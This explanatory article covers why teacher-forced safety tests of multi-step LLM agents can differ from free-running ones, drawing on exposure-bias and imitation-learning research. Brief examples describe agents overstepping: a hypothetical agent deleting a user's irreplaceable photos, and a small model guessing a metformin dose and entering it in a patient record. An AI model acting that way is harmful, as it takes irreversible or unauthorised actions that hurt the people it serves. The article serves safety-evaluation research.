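# Measuring the gap between teacher-forced and free-running safety scores in multi-step agents

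## Given histories and the agent's own histories

A language-model agent works on a task by calling tools. The model writes an action, such as a shell command or a database query. Software executes the action and adds the result, as text, to the model's input for its next action. The history for an output is everything the model receives before producing it: the task, its earlier thoughts and actions, and the results. For plain text, the usual term is "prefix".

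To measure how often such an agent breaks a safety rule, a tester must choose where the histories come from. The tester can take them from a reference trajectory, which is a recorded or edited run that counts as correct, and check only the action the agent would take next, which gives a teacher-forced score. Or the tester can start the agent on the task and let it run without intervening, so that every history after the opening one results from the agent's own actions. This gives a free-running score. The two scores can differ for the same agent on the same tasks, and an agent in real use always runs freely.

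### One task scored twice

ToolEmu is a benchmark of 144 multi-step tasks with simulated tools. In one task, a user whose disk is almost full asks the agent to delete files and free as much space as possible. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) gives this task as an example of an implicit assumption. The request is legitimate, but the agent has to infer that important files should stay.

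Suppose a careful operator records a safe run on this task. (The run and the percentages below are fictional.) The operator lists the large folders with their sizes and dates of last use, looks inside the biggest, asks the user which can be deleted, and deletes some old installers and a browser cache.

To get a teacher-forced score, the tester stops the recording before each of these four actions, gives the agent the history up to that point, and checks the agent's proposed action against a rule such as "delete nothing the user might need without asking". The tester then discards the proposal and moves on to the next point. At step two, the agent sees the operator's careful listing regardless of what it proposed at step one.

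In a free run, every action the agent takes stays in its history. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), a paper on training computer-use agents, describes the kind of detector needed to score such a run. It checks for a forbidden event after every action, and a single hazard at any step makes the whole run unsafe.

Suppose the agent starts 90% of its own runs with a detailed listing like the operator's, and the other 10% with a bare listing of names and sizes. Both openings are harmless. The agent's next action deletes something the user needs 1% of the time after a detailed listing and 40% of the time after a bare one, where a folder of family photographs looks like any other 40 GB folder. The teacher-forced violation rate at step two is 1%, because the recording contains only the detailed listing. The free-running rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40% = 4.9%. The agent behaves the same way after each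 kind of listing in both tests, so the gap comes entirely from the different mix of listings.

Something like this is plausible for real models. Plaut found that all 19 open-weight models he ran on ToolEmu typically acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. A recording in which the operator investigates first would give those models more information than they tend to gather on their own.

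The free-running rate may also be lower than the teacher-forced rate. An agent that nearly always stops after step one to ask the user a question will rarely reach a point where it could delete anything, whereas under teacher forcing it starts from that point every time. At step one, the two scores must agree, apart from sampling noise, because the history there is just the task.

The 1% and the 4.9% are step violation rates. A step violation rate is the probability that the action at a given step breaks a safety rule. In free running, it is counted only among runs with no earlier violation. The episode violation rate is the probability that a run contains at least one violation. The safety gap is the free-running violation rate minus the teacher-forced rate on the same tasks and under the same rules, which is 3.9 percentage points at step two of the example. "Safety gap" is not an established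 term in this sense. It is modeled on measures of the quality of generated text, and the rest of the vocabulary also comes from that research.

### Teacher forcing and exposure bias

A language model generates text autoregressively. It produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of each token depends on all the tokens before it, so the probability of a whole text is a product:

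$$p(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}).$$

In standard training, the tokens to the right of the bar come from text that someone else wrote, but in use, the model writes all of them except the user's prompt.

Training on correct earlier values predates language models of this kind. In *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks*, Williams and Zipser (1989) worked on networks whose outputs feed back in as inputs. They gave the name "teacher forcing" to a technique they described as already common, which replaces the network's actual output with the correct value, wherever one exists, in all later computation. (Machine Learning Mastery's *What is Teacher Forcing for Recurrent Neural Networks?* quotes the sentence.) It is like an exam in linked parts where the teacher marks each answer and then gives the student the correct one to use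 in the next part.

*Flipped Classroom* (2022), a paper on time-series forecasting, notes that a network converges noticeably faster when it trains on correct inputs than when it trains on its own predictions, because errors accumulate over successive predictions, especially early in training. In *Professor Forcing* (2016), Lamb, Goyal and colleagues used "free-running" for the mode in which a network's inputs are its own earlier outputs.

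Two 2015 papers made the mismatch a research problem for text. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, described how an early mistake, fed back into the model as input, may put the model in a region it never met in training, where the mistake can quickly grow. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, introduced the term exposure bias for the discrepancy that arises when a model has seen only the training data and never its own predictions. It is more useful to apply the term to the loss of quality that people attribute to training on reference prefixes and then generating from the model's own, because the loss is what can be measured.

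Bengio and colleagues tested a remedy called scheduled sampling. At each token during training, it randomly feeds in either the true previous token or one from the model, and the chance of using the model's token rises as training goes on. On image captioning, this raised BLEU-4, a measure of word overlap with human captions, from 28.8 to 30.6. Feeding in the model's tokens from the very start gave only 11.2. Scheduled sampling with random tokens in place of the model's gave 29.2, so a little of the gain may have come from noise alone. Scheduled sampling also helped on sentence parsing, but Bengio and colleagues said they could not tell whether it had reduced the mismatch between training and free-running histories or only overfitting. An improvement from a training method is therefore weak evidence about the size of the mismatch, which has to be measured separately.

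Ranzato and colleagues also found a flaw in the remedy. Suppose the reference text is "I took a long walk" and the model has produced "I took a walk". Training still uses the fifth word of the reference as the target, so the model learns to write "walk" twice. Once the model's output differs from the reference, the next item in the reference may be the wrong answer. For the same reason, a tester cannot score a free-running agent by comparing its fourth action with the operator's fourth action.

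### The same problem as imitation

Researchers who train machines to copy an expert, in robotics and elsewhere, use different terms for these ideas. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state. Behaviour cloning is supervised training of a policy on pairs of states and actions that an expert produced. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) maps these terms onto text generation. The prefix is the state, the next token is the action, and appending the token to the prefix is the transition to the next state. With a suitable loss, teacher forcing is behaviour cloning, and generating text is running the policy.

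This mismatch is called covariate shift. The mix of histories a model encounters in use differs from the mix in training or testing, although the right action for a given history may be the same. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the usual consequence. A small deviation leads the learner to a less familiar state, where it is less accurate, so the next deviation is larger. In the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the length of the run.

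Covariate shift is a broader idea than exposure bias, which is a claim about the effects of a training method. The distinction matters in practice. An agent trained entirely by reinforcement learning on its own runs cannot have acquired exposure bias in that training, but a test on someone else's histories can still misjudge the agent, because those are not the histories it will meet.

A shift from given histories to the agent's own may do no harm, because a model may return to normal output after a damaged history (self-recovery). But its own earlier errors may also raise its error rate (self-conditioning). *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (Shen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) argues that models never learn to recover in supervised fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on example outputs), because the input goes back to the correct text after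 every wrong prediction. It is a position paper that argues from the training objective, so how far large models recover anyway needs to be tested.

### What changes when the model acts

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, set out the agent's case in a form that needs little adjustment. Let $x$ be the task, $a_t$ the agent's action at step $t$ (any written reasoning included), and $o_t$ the observation that the environment returns. The history at step $t$ is

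$$h_t=(x,a_1,o_1,\dots,a_{t-1},o_{t-1}),$$

and the agent's policy $\pi$ draws the next action from it: $a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid h_t)$. Write $d_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the distribution of histories in the reference trajectories and $d_\pi$ for the distribution of histories that result when the agent acts for itself, with a superscript $t$ where one particular step matters. A teacher-forced score averages over $h_t\sim d_{\mathrm{ref}}^t$ and a free-running score over $h_t\sim d_\pi^t$. The model's weights do not fix $d_\pi$ on their own. It depends on the environment and the prompt as well, and on the method of choosing tokens from the model's probabilities.

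In training, teacher forcing replaces the model's text with the correct text at every token. A teacher-forced test of an agent supplies only the history, and the agent writes its whole next thought and action freely. The test will therefore catch an agent that reasons itself into a bad deletion within a single step, but it misses what the agent's own earlier steps would have led to.

When a text generator produces a token, the token joins the prefix and nothing else changes. An agent's action can also alter files, accounts or records, and the environment responds. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* that covariate shift can therefore enter through the state of the environment as well as through the agent's own past words. They study software-repair agents in runs of up to 80 turns. When they compared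 the runs of a smaller "student" model with those of a stronger expert, the shift grew worse as the runs went on. In one run, the expert took over and fixed a bug after the student had spent 29 turns failing to locate it, a history that an expert working alone would be very unlikely to produce.

Plaut gives an example of a run in which the agent's own mistakes produce an unusual history. A user asks for a patient's dose of the diabetes drug metformin to be increased, without specifying the new dose. The agent, a small model (Qwen 2.5 7B), tries to update the record without having read it, and the tool returns an error. The agent then lists the patient's documents, finds that the last change raised the dose from 500 mg to 1,000 mg, and guesses 1,500 mg, which it enters in the record. The run scored 1 out of 3 for safety. A reference run by a careful clerk would contain neither the failed update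 nor the guess, so a test on that run would not show what the model does after either.

Some of this harm is permanent. A text generator can follow a clumsy sentence with a better one, and a reader may still judge the whole passage acceptable. But if the disk-space agent deletes the only copy of the photographs at step two, behaving safely from step three onwards does not bring them back. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) similarly notes that an agent may finish with a harmless-looking reply after leaking data or making an unsafe tool call. An episode can therefore be unsafe even when the text shows self-recovery.

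Agents also often have several acceptable actions. This is true of text generators to a degree (an image has many valid captions, as Bengio and colleagues remark, while most sentences have one correct parse). According to Plaut, an agent on ToolEmu typically gets full marks for safety if it refuses, if it offers the user clear options without acting, or if it gathers information and then acts on a safe plan. These responses differ a lot in helpfulness, with a refusal typically scoring 0 out of 3 and the well-informed action scoring 3. Refusal is not always safe, since in one ToolEmu task the agent must send firefighters to a burning building. A test that required the operator's exact action would count a sensible question to the user as a failure, so a violation here means breaking a rule, not merely departing from the recording.

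### Why rewritten demonstrations raise the stakes

Developers increasingly train agents on runs that someone, often another model, has corrected. *Guided by Trajectories* (2026) does this to improve quality. It generates tool-use runs, repairs the poor ones, and fine-tunes a model on the repaired runs and the good originals. *On-Policy Self-Evolution* applies the idea to safety. It argues that expert demonstrations rarely cover an agent's own failures, and that cloning the failed runs unchanged would teach the unsafe actions, so its method builds repaired targets from the failures. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) works one action at a time. It splits a harmful goal, such as wiping a system directory, into innocent-looking requests over several turns, then pairs the history up to a given point with a safe action that has passed an audit.

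A rewritten demonstration is a reference trajectory made by editing an unsafe or flawed run into a safe one. How far its histories lie from the agent's own depends on the edit. If the editor replaces only the first unsafe action and ends the trajectory there, the history before that action is one that some agent produced. If the agent being trained produced it, $d_{\mathrm{ref}}$ starts out close to $d_\pi$ at that step, but $d_\pi$ shifts as training changes the agent. If the editor corrects the whole run, each later safe action follows a history of safe, sensible actions that the agent may seldom or never produce by itself.

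In the disk-space task, an editor might take a run that began with a bare listing and ended in the loss of the photographs, and turn it into the operator's run, with a detailed listing, a question to the user and modest deletions. Fine-tuning on many such runs should make the detailed listing more common. But if the agent still sometimes opens with the bare listing, its training contains no example of what to do next, because the editor removed them all. A teacher-forced test on further runs from the same editor also leaves this case out.

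## Comparing output after reference text and after the model's own text

If a language model writes worse after its own text than after human-written text, then giving it human-written text should improve its next words. He, Zhang and colleagues tested this prediction on small models in *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019; final version published at EMNLP 2021). By 2019, many researchers had proposed replacements for teacher forcing, but hardly any had measured how much harm exposure bias does.

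### Switching the prefix

They began by informally reading samples. They trained a transformer (the network design behind most current language models) on Wikipedia articles and had it continue from four kinds of prefix. Two kinds started with the first 20 tokens of a real article, followed by 100 tokens either from the same article or generated by the model. The other two were 120 tokens of nonsense, either real text with its words shuffled or words picked at random from the vocabulary.

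One of the articles was about Frank Headlam, an air vice marshal born in 1914. After 100 tokens of the real article, the model wrote about Headlam's squadron and his promotion to squadron leader. After 100 tokens of its own text, it made him a flying instructor at "Moth City" and had him fly jets and Japanese Zero fighters "in large numbers". These facts are absurd, but the prose is about as good as it was after the real article. After the shuffled article, the model wrote a sensible sentence about a wing commander who replaced Headlam in October 1942. Even after random words, it wrote something roughly like English, in which a party official had died "of mild cancer of the left foot".

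He et al. expected the model to write visibly worse text after its own prefixes than after reference prefixes, but they saw no noticeable difference. The model also wrote readable text after nonsense prefixes, which they took as evidence of self-recovery. Nobody can see a difference of a few percent by reading samples, so they also defined two ratios to measure it.

### EB-M, a ratio for whole continuations

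Let $P_D$ be the distribution of real text and $P_M$ the distribution of the model's text. They correspond to $d_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $d_\pi$ for an agent. To compute EB-M (the M stands for "marginal"), the tester generates text in three steps:

1. Draw a prompt $C$ of 20 tokens from real text.
2. Draw the next $l$ tokens, the prefix, either from $P_D$ (the real continuation) or from $P_M$ (the model's continuation).
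3. Let the model write $g$ further tokens, and keep only those for scoring.

EB-M is the score after real prefixes divided by the score after the model's own:

$$\text{EB-M}(M,l,f)=\frac{f\left(P_{M\mid D}^{\,l+1:l+g},\;P_D^{\,l+1:l+g}\right)}{f\left(P_{M\mid M}^{\,l+1:l+g},\;P_D^{\,l+1:l+g}\right)}.$$

Here $P_{M\mid D}$ is the distribution of the model's continuations after real prefixes, $P_{M\mid M}$ is their distribution after the model's own prefixes, and $f$ is any score that compares generated passages with real ones and is higher for better text. A value of 1 means real prefixes make no difference to the score, and 1.05 means they raise it by 5%.

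For $f$, He and colleagues used three measures of word overlap (BLEU, Nist and METEOR) and two of variety. BLEU usually compares an output with a few correct answers. Open-ended text has no correct answer, so they compared the model's continuations with 10,000 real passages that were not in its training data. The score then depends on how many of the model's one- to three-word sequences also occur in the real passages. Backward BLEU, one of the measures of variety, swaps the roles of the two sets, so it falls if the model keeps producing the same few phrases.

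This kind of scoring ignores the prefix, so a continuation about football can score well after a prefix about hurricanes. He et al. acknowledged this problem. They also acknowledged that, from the second token of a continuation onwards, the history includes the model's own words even if the prefix was real. They kept continuations to 20 tokens to limit the second problem, and defined another ratio to avoid both.

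### EB-C, a ratio for the next word

EB-C (C for "conditional") considers only one word after the prefix. It compares the probabilities that the model gives to every possible next word with the true probabilities after the same prefix. Averaging the distance between the two over many prefixes gives what He and colleagues call the conditional generation deviation:

$$\text{CGD}(M\mid H(l))=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim H(l)}\big[d(P_M(\cdot\mid h),\,P_D(\cdot\mid h))\big].$$

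Each $h$ is a real prompt followed by $l$ tokens from the source $H$, which is either real text ($D$) or the model ($M$). The distance $d$ is one of two standard choices. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, $\tfrac12\sum_w|P(w)-Q(w)|$, and runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Jensen–Shannon divergence averages how far each distribution lies from the midpoint between them. A lower CGD is better, so the model's own prefixes go on top this time:

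$$\text{EB-C}(M,l,d)=\frac{\text{CGD}(M\mid M(l),d)}{\text{CGD}(M\mid D(l),d)}.$$

As with EB-M, a value above 1 means that the model does worse after its own text.

He et al. give a small example in which EB-C is large. A language has two words, A and B, every text is two words long, and the four possible texts (AA, AB, BA and BB) are equally common. A flawed model starts with A 90% of the time. Its second word is A 90% of the time after A and 50% of the time after B.

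The true probability of each second word is always 0.5. After A, the model's distribution is therefore off by a total variation of ½(|0.9 − 0.5| + |0.1 − 0.5|) = 0.4. After B, it is exactly right. Real texts start with A half the time, so

$$\text{CGD}(M\mid D)=0.5\times0.4+0.5\times0=0.20,$$

while the model's own texts start with A nine times in ten:

$$\text{CGD}(M\mid M)=0.9\times0.4+0.1\times0=0.36.$$

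EB-C is 0.36 / 0.20 = 1.8. As with the two folder listings in the disk-space task, the difference comes entirely from how often each opening occurs. If the model started with A only 10% of the time, CGD on its own prefixes would be 0.04 and EB-C would be 0.2, so the model would look five times better on its own text than on real text.

### Would teacher forcing produce such a model?

He et al. doubted that ordinary training would produce a model that prefers the openings it handles worst. If the model is more accurate after B, it has probably seen more examples that start with B, so training should also have taught it to start with B more often.

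They also argued more generally that the teacher-forcing objective applies to the free-running model, even though every prefix in training is real. Teacher forcing minimizes the average of $-\log P_\theta(W)$ over real texts $W$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. This average equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_D\,\|\,P_\theta)$, another measure of the distance between two distributions, plus a constant that does not depend on the model. The model samples from $P_\theta$ when it runs freely, so reaching the lowest possible loss requires its free-running text to be distributed exactly like real text.

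The flawed two-word model would have a high training loss, averaging about 3.1 bits per text, compared with 2 bits for the best possible model when the four texts are equally likely. Ordinary training would therefore push it strongly towards the right answer.

But real models stop short of the lowest possible loss, and the argument does not settle where the remaining errors are. The divergence splits into a sum over positions:

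$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_D\,\|\,P_\theta)=\sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\mathbb{E}_{W_{1:l}\sim P_D}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_D(\cdot\mid W_{1:l})\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot\mid W_{1:l})\big)\Big].$$

Every expectation in the loss is over real prefixes. The loss therefore penalizes the model for drifting away from real text, but it has no term for what the model does after drifting, at a prefix that never occurs in the data. The model's behaviour there depends on how well it generalizes. This hardly matters if the model rarely drifts, but it becomes important if the model drifts often.

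The argument from frequency also depends on the model's habits and its examples coming from the same data. That may not be true of an agent fine-tuned on rewritten demonstrations, because the openings the agent often writes may come from earlier training and be missing from the new data.

### The experiments

He and colleagues used wiki-103, a collection of Wikipedia text with about 101 million words for training. They trained their main model, a 16-layer Transformer-XL (a transformer designed for long text), on half of the training data and kept the other half as real passages for scoring. They also trained a three-layer LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of it.

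EB-C needs the true probability of every next word, and nobody knows that for Wikipedia. The experiment therefore used a synthetic setting in which one model played the part of the truth. He and colleagues trained a 16-layer Transformer-XL on all of wiki-103 and declared its distribution to be $P_D$. They sampled an artificial training set from it, about as large as the original, and trained a fresh four-layer model on that. The smaller model was far from a perfect copy. Its perplexity on real test text was 84, against 24 for the larger one. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each position.)

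For every measurement, they drew 10,000 samples and repeated the procedure ten times with different random seeds. These are the averages for the transformers, with rows for shuffled real prefixes as a comparison:

| Measure | 20 tokens | 30 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EB-M, BLEU | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.003 | 1.001 | 1.003 |
| EB-M, backward BLEU | 1.002 | 1.006 | 1.005 | 1.008 | 1.010 |
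| EB-M, BLEU, shuffled prefix | 1.059 | 1.070 | 1.082 | 1.102 | 1.112 |
| EB-C, total variation | 1.005 | 1.010 | 1.001 | 1.002 | 1.000 |
| EB-C, Jensen–Shannon | 1.019 | 1.027 | 1.013 | 1.011 | 1.009 |
| EB-C, Jensen–Shannon, shuffled prefix | 1.885 | 1.886 | 1.869 | 1.886 | 1.926 |

With the model's own prefixes, EB-M is at most 1.010 for the transformer and 1.006 for the LSTM. EB-C lies between 1.000 and 1.027. So real prefixes improved the output by less than 3% on every measure, and often by no measurable amount.

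Exposure bias, as usually described, also predicts that the ratio grows with prefix length, because errors build up. EB-C shows no such growth, and its Jensen–Shannon version is lower at 100 tokens than at 20. Backward BLEU rises slightly but fairly steadily, from 1.002 to 1.010, which suggests that the model's text becomes slightly less varied the longer it has been writing. The longest prefixes were only 100 tokens, about a paragraph, and a single file listing in an agent's history can be longer.

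The shuffled prefixes show that the ratios can detect damage but have very different scales. Shuffling all the words in a 20-token prefix raises EB-M on BLEU to only 1.059, because BLEU mostly reflects whether short phrases look normal. An EB-M of 1.003 is small compared with that, but the same value would look negligible on EB-C, where shuffled text scores 1.9. Replacing 30% of the tokens in a real prefix with random ones caused a loss of about 10% on EB-M.

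### Human ratings

BLEU often agrees poorly with human judgement, so He and colleagues also paid crowdworkers to rate 20-token continuations from 0 to 5. The workers first rated quality (grammar, information and logic) without seeing the prefix, so that errors in the prefix would not lower the rating. Then they saw the prefix and rated how well the continuation fitted it. Each of the 250 passages per condition received five ratings.

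Quality averaged 3.74 after real prefixes and 3.72 after model prefixes at 20 tokens, 3.37 and 3.33 at 40, and 3.61 and 3.59 at 60. The ratios are 1.005 to 1.012, with a standard deviation of about 0.02 between repetitions, so this gap could be noise. The gap in consistency with the prefix was larger, at 3% to 4% (3.43 against 3.31 at 20 tokens and 3.93 against 3.80 at 60). Neither gap grew much with length.

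The consistency result is hard to interpret. A continuation can hardly be consistent with a confused prefix, so some of the gap may come from the prefix rather than the 20 tokens under test. He and colleagues acknowledged this. They repeated the ratings with top-k sampling, in which the model picks only from its 40 most probable next words. The consistency gap shrank to at most 1.5%, perhaps because the model's prefixes had improved. The quality gap was about 2%.

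The main experiments did not use top-k sampling because it could hide an exposure-bias problem. A model that picks only likely words writes prefixes that are closer to real text. The result of the comparison therefore depends on the sampling method as well as the model.

### Measuring self-recovery

To find out whether damage grows or fades, He and colleagues put some distance between the damaged prefix and the text they scored. The model received $l$ damaged tokens, wrote $l_{\mathrm{gap}}$ tokens that nobody scored, and then wrote $g$ tokens that counted. For comparison, it also wrote $g$ tokens after a clean prefix of the same total length, $l'=l+l_{\mathrm{gap}}$:

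$$\text{EB-M}_{\text{gap}}=\frac{f\left(P_{M\mid D(l')}^{\,l'+1:l'+g},\;P_D^{\,l'+1:l'+g}\right)}{f\left(P_{M\mid D_{\text{shuffle}}(l)}^{\,l'+1:l'+g},\;P_D^{\,l'+1:l'+g}\right)}.$$

If errors compounded, the ratio would rise with the length of the gap. It fell in every case they tried, both for shuffled prefixes and for prefixes with 30% random tokens, and also when measured with a matching version of EB-C. They hypothesized that self-recovery offsets the harm from the model's own imperfect prefixes and keeps it from building up. The experiment shows that the model recovers from artificial damage, but not how much it recovers from its ordinary mistakes.

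A model could well respond differently to scrambled text than to its own mistakes. Scrambled text gives the model nothing coherent to continue, so the easiest continuation is a new, normal sentence. A model's ordinary mistakes are usually fluent, so the model can build on them. Once the text has Headlam flying Zeros, a good next sentence may be about his time in Japan. A falling ratio would make that sentence look like recovery, because BLEU against 10,000 unrelated passages measures a return to normal English, not whether the story is true.

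In a small translation test, He et al. forced a German-to-English model to begin its output with three random words. For a sentence meaning "so I drove to the court", the forced opening was "ge bor last", and the model continued with "year, i went to court". The German sentence stayed intact, so the model could recover the right meaning as well as normal English. An agent's task description also stays in its history. He et al. cautioned that recovery in a few translations does not rule out serious exposure bias in translation, and the sentences were too short for errors to build up.

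### What the ratios can miss

A ratio near 1 means that the two scores are similar, but both can be bad. At a prefix length of 20, EB-C on total variation was 1.005, from scores of 0.294 on the model's own prefixes and 0.293 on real ones. On average, the model put almost 30% of its probability on the wrong words in both conditions. A ratio can also be large when both errors are too small to matter much in practice. If the errors in the two-word example were ten times smaller, CGD would be 0.036 and 0.020, but EB-C would still be 1.8. Ratios of violation rates have the same problem when violations are rare. Anyone who reports such a ratio should also report both scores.

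A unigram model ignores context and picks each word by its overall frequency. Its continuations have the same distribution after any prefix, so its EB-M is exactly 1, a perfect score, even though its text is useless. He and colleagues use this example to show that their measures assess only exposure bias, not how well a model writes. An agent that refused every request would get a similarly perfect score.

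A real example comes from tests of EB-C on two models trained as generative adversarial networks (GANs). In this kind of training, a second network tries to tell the model's text from real text, and the model learns to fool it, so training uses text that the model wrote. One of the two, ScratchGAN, had EB-C values mostly below 1, meaning that it did better after its own text than after real text. This is good evidence that EB-C responds to what it is meant to measure. But ScratchGAN's developers reported that it still wrote worse text overall than a model trained by teacher forcing.

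A more serious limit on EB-C is that it needs a true distribution. In the synthetic setting, the large Transformer-XL's predictions serve as the truth even after garbled prefixes, which it never saw in training. The value of 1.88 for shuffled text therefore measures how much two networks' predictions differ on garbled text, and part of the difference may come from the Transformer-XL rather than the model being tested. This affects the model's own prefixes less, because they are much closer to normal text. For real text there is no such reference network, and the only way to learn what should follow a model's prefix is to have people write it.

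He et al. warned against one shortcut around this, which is to score both outputs by how well they match a reference answer. In their example, the question is "What did you do yesterday?" and the only reference answer is "I watched a movie." A model that answers "I went to school" gives a good reply but gets a low score. If it is given the first two words of the reference, "I watched", it is much more likely to match the rest. The gap between the two scores would look like exposure bias, but it comes from giving the model part of the answer. A fair test needs to judge whether "to school" is a good way to continue "I went". He et al. made this kind of judgement with EB-C, but left doing so for dialogue and translation to future work. Agent tasks are constrained in the same way as dialogue and translation, and an operator's recorded listing of folder sizes can also give away part of the answer.

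Real and model-written prefixes also differ in many ways at once, including topic, style and accuracy, so even a clear gap would not show which difference caused it. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) uses a later design that narrows down the cause for answers made up of a series of checkable items. It keeps the model's own earlier answers but edits selected ones, replacing wrong items with right ones or right items with random wrong ones. It then has the model produce a later item again and compares the result with the same case without edits.

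The results of He and colleagues are mainly of historical interest because they come from models trained on a hundred million words or fewer, which is tiny by current standards. Those models wrote encyclopedia prose without instructions, tools or a task to finish. Arora and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about error accumulation using a measure based on imitation learning, partly because they asked a different question about the same kind of text. Agent studies can still use the method of holding the model fixed, changing the source of its history and comparing what it does next.

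## Measuring how errors accumulate against an expert

He and colleagues compared what a model writes after two kinds of prefix at one point in a text. An agent passes through many such points in a run, so a tester may want to measure the total gap, which is how much worse a whole run goes than the agent's score on someone else's runs would suggest. Imitation learning researchers had worked out limits on that total by 2010, and Arora and colleagues turned them into a measure for text.

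### From per-step error to regret

Consider an expert $\pi^*$ that always takes the same action after the same history, and a learner $\pi$ trained to copy it. A run lasts $T$ steps. The per-step error is how often the learner's action would differ from the expert's on the expert's own histories:

$$\epsilon_t=\Pr_{h_t\sim d_{\mathrm{ref}}^t,\;a_t\sim\pi}\big[a_t\neq\pi^*(h_t)\big],\qquad \epsilon=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t.$$

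This is a teacher-forced score. Let each step of a run have a cost between 0 and 1, and let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost when the learner $\pi$ chooses its own actions. The regret, $J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)$, is how much higher this expected total is for the learner than for the expert $\pi^*$.

Until the learner first does something different, its run is one that the expert could have produced. The probability that the first difference comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\epsilon_t$. After that, the per-step error is no guide to the learner's behaviour, because it comes from histories without mistakes. In the worst case, step $t$ and every later step cost 1 where the expert's would have cost 0. Adding up the possibilities gives

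$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}(T-t+1)\,\epsilon_t\;\le\;T^2\epsilon.$$

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved an upper bound on regret that grows with the square of the run's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give this bound as $T^2\epsilon$ and note that it is tight, meaning that regret does grow this fast on some problems.

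Take a run of 20 steps and a per-step error of 1%. The number of bad steps to expect depends on what a mistake does to the steps after it:

| Effect of a mistake | Expected bad steps out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None on later steps | 0.20 |
| Swaps right and wrong until the next mistake | 1.86 |
| Spoils every later step | 1.97 |
| Spoils every later step, and all the error falls on step one | 4.00 |

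The 0.20 is $T\epsilon$. The 1.97 is the sum of $1-0.99^t$ over the 20 steps. The 1.86 comes from a formula by Kääriäinen, quoted by Ross and colleagues, for a model that has to copy the previous item in a string of zeros and ones, so a second error cancels the first. The 4.00 is $T^2\epsilon$. Only an unusual learner reaches it, one that has a 20% chance of erring at step one and no chance of erring later on the expert's histories. Its average error is still 1% per step, but a mistake at step one makes all 20 steps wrong.

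Because of the weights $T-t+1$, an early departure can do more damage than a late one. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, derived a similar weighted sum for dialogue agents trained on fixed histories, using a distance between the two policies' action probabilities instead of a count of differences. They conclude that errors compound quadratically, but the inequality only shows that errors can grow no faster than that. They also derived a matching sum for the errors of a simulated user, which matters for free-running tests because many of them use simulated users or tools. In one of their examples, a simulated user praises a flawed edit that a real person would reject. Over a long conversation, such errors could also add up quadratically.

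For safety testing, it matters that $\epsilon$ counts every departure from the expert, harmless or not. In the disk-space example, the teacher-forced violation rate was 0% at step one and 1% at step two, an average of 0.5%. Using that average as $\epsilon$ in $T^2\epsilon$ with $T=2$ gives 2%, but the free-running agent broke the rule 4.9% of the time. The theorem still holds because $\epsilon$ should also include the agent's departures from the operator's opening in 10% of runs, when it made a bare listing that broke no rule. A tester therefore cannot use a teacher-forced violation rate multiplied by $T^2$ as an upper limit.

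The episode violation rate can't grow quadratically at all. It counts an unsafe run once, however many violations the run contains. If the expert never breaks the rule, a run can be unsafe only if the learner departs from the expert somewhere, and the probability of that is at most $\epsilon_1+\dots+\epsilon_T=T\epsilon$. In the 20-step example, this is 20%. (If every step carries the same 1% chance of a first departure, the exact figure is 18.2%.)

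### Asking the expert about the learner's runs

Ross and colleagues proposed a training method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), that changes how regret grows. In its simplest form, it works like this:

1. Train the learner on the expert's runs.
2. Let the learner act, and record the histories it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done at each of those histories.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and go back to step 2.

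The learner chooses the histories and the expert supplies the actions, so the training data comes to include the learner's mistakes along with good ways to continue after them. After enough rounds (on the order of $uT$), at least one of the learners produced along the way satisfies

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+u\,T\,\epsilon_N+O(1).$$

Here $\epsilon_N$ is the error of the best single policy on all the histories collected over $N$ rounds, and the $O(1)$ term does not grow with $T$. $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and regret grows in proportion to $T$. If even the expert cannot recover, $u$ is as large as $T$ and the bound is quadratic again.

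With $T=20$, $\epsilon_N=0.01$ and $u=1$, the middle term is 0.2. With $u=20$ it is 4, the same as for plain copying. If an agent deletes the only copy of some photographs, $u$ depends on how the tester scores the deletion. If the tester counts 1 for the deletion and nothing afterwards, $u$ can be 1. If the tester counts 1 for every step with the photographs missing, $u$ is close to $T$, because no expert can bring them back.

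$\epsilon$ is also measured on the expert's runs, whereas $\epsilon_N$ is measured on histories that include the learner's mistakes, where copying the expert may be harder. A small $\epsilon$ therefore doesn't guarantee a small $\epsilon_N$.

An editor who replaces only the first unsafe action in the agent's own run is doing step 3. If the editor rewrites the whole run, the result is another expert run for step 1.

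### A measure of accumulated error for text

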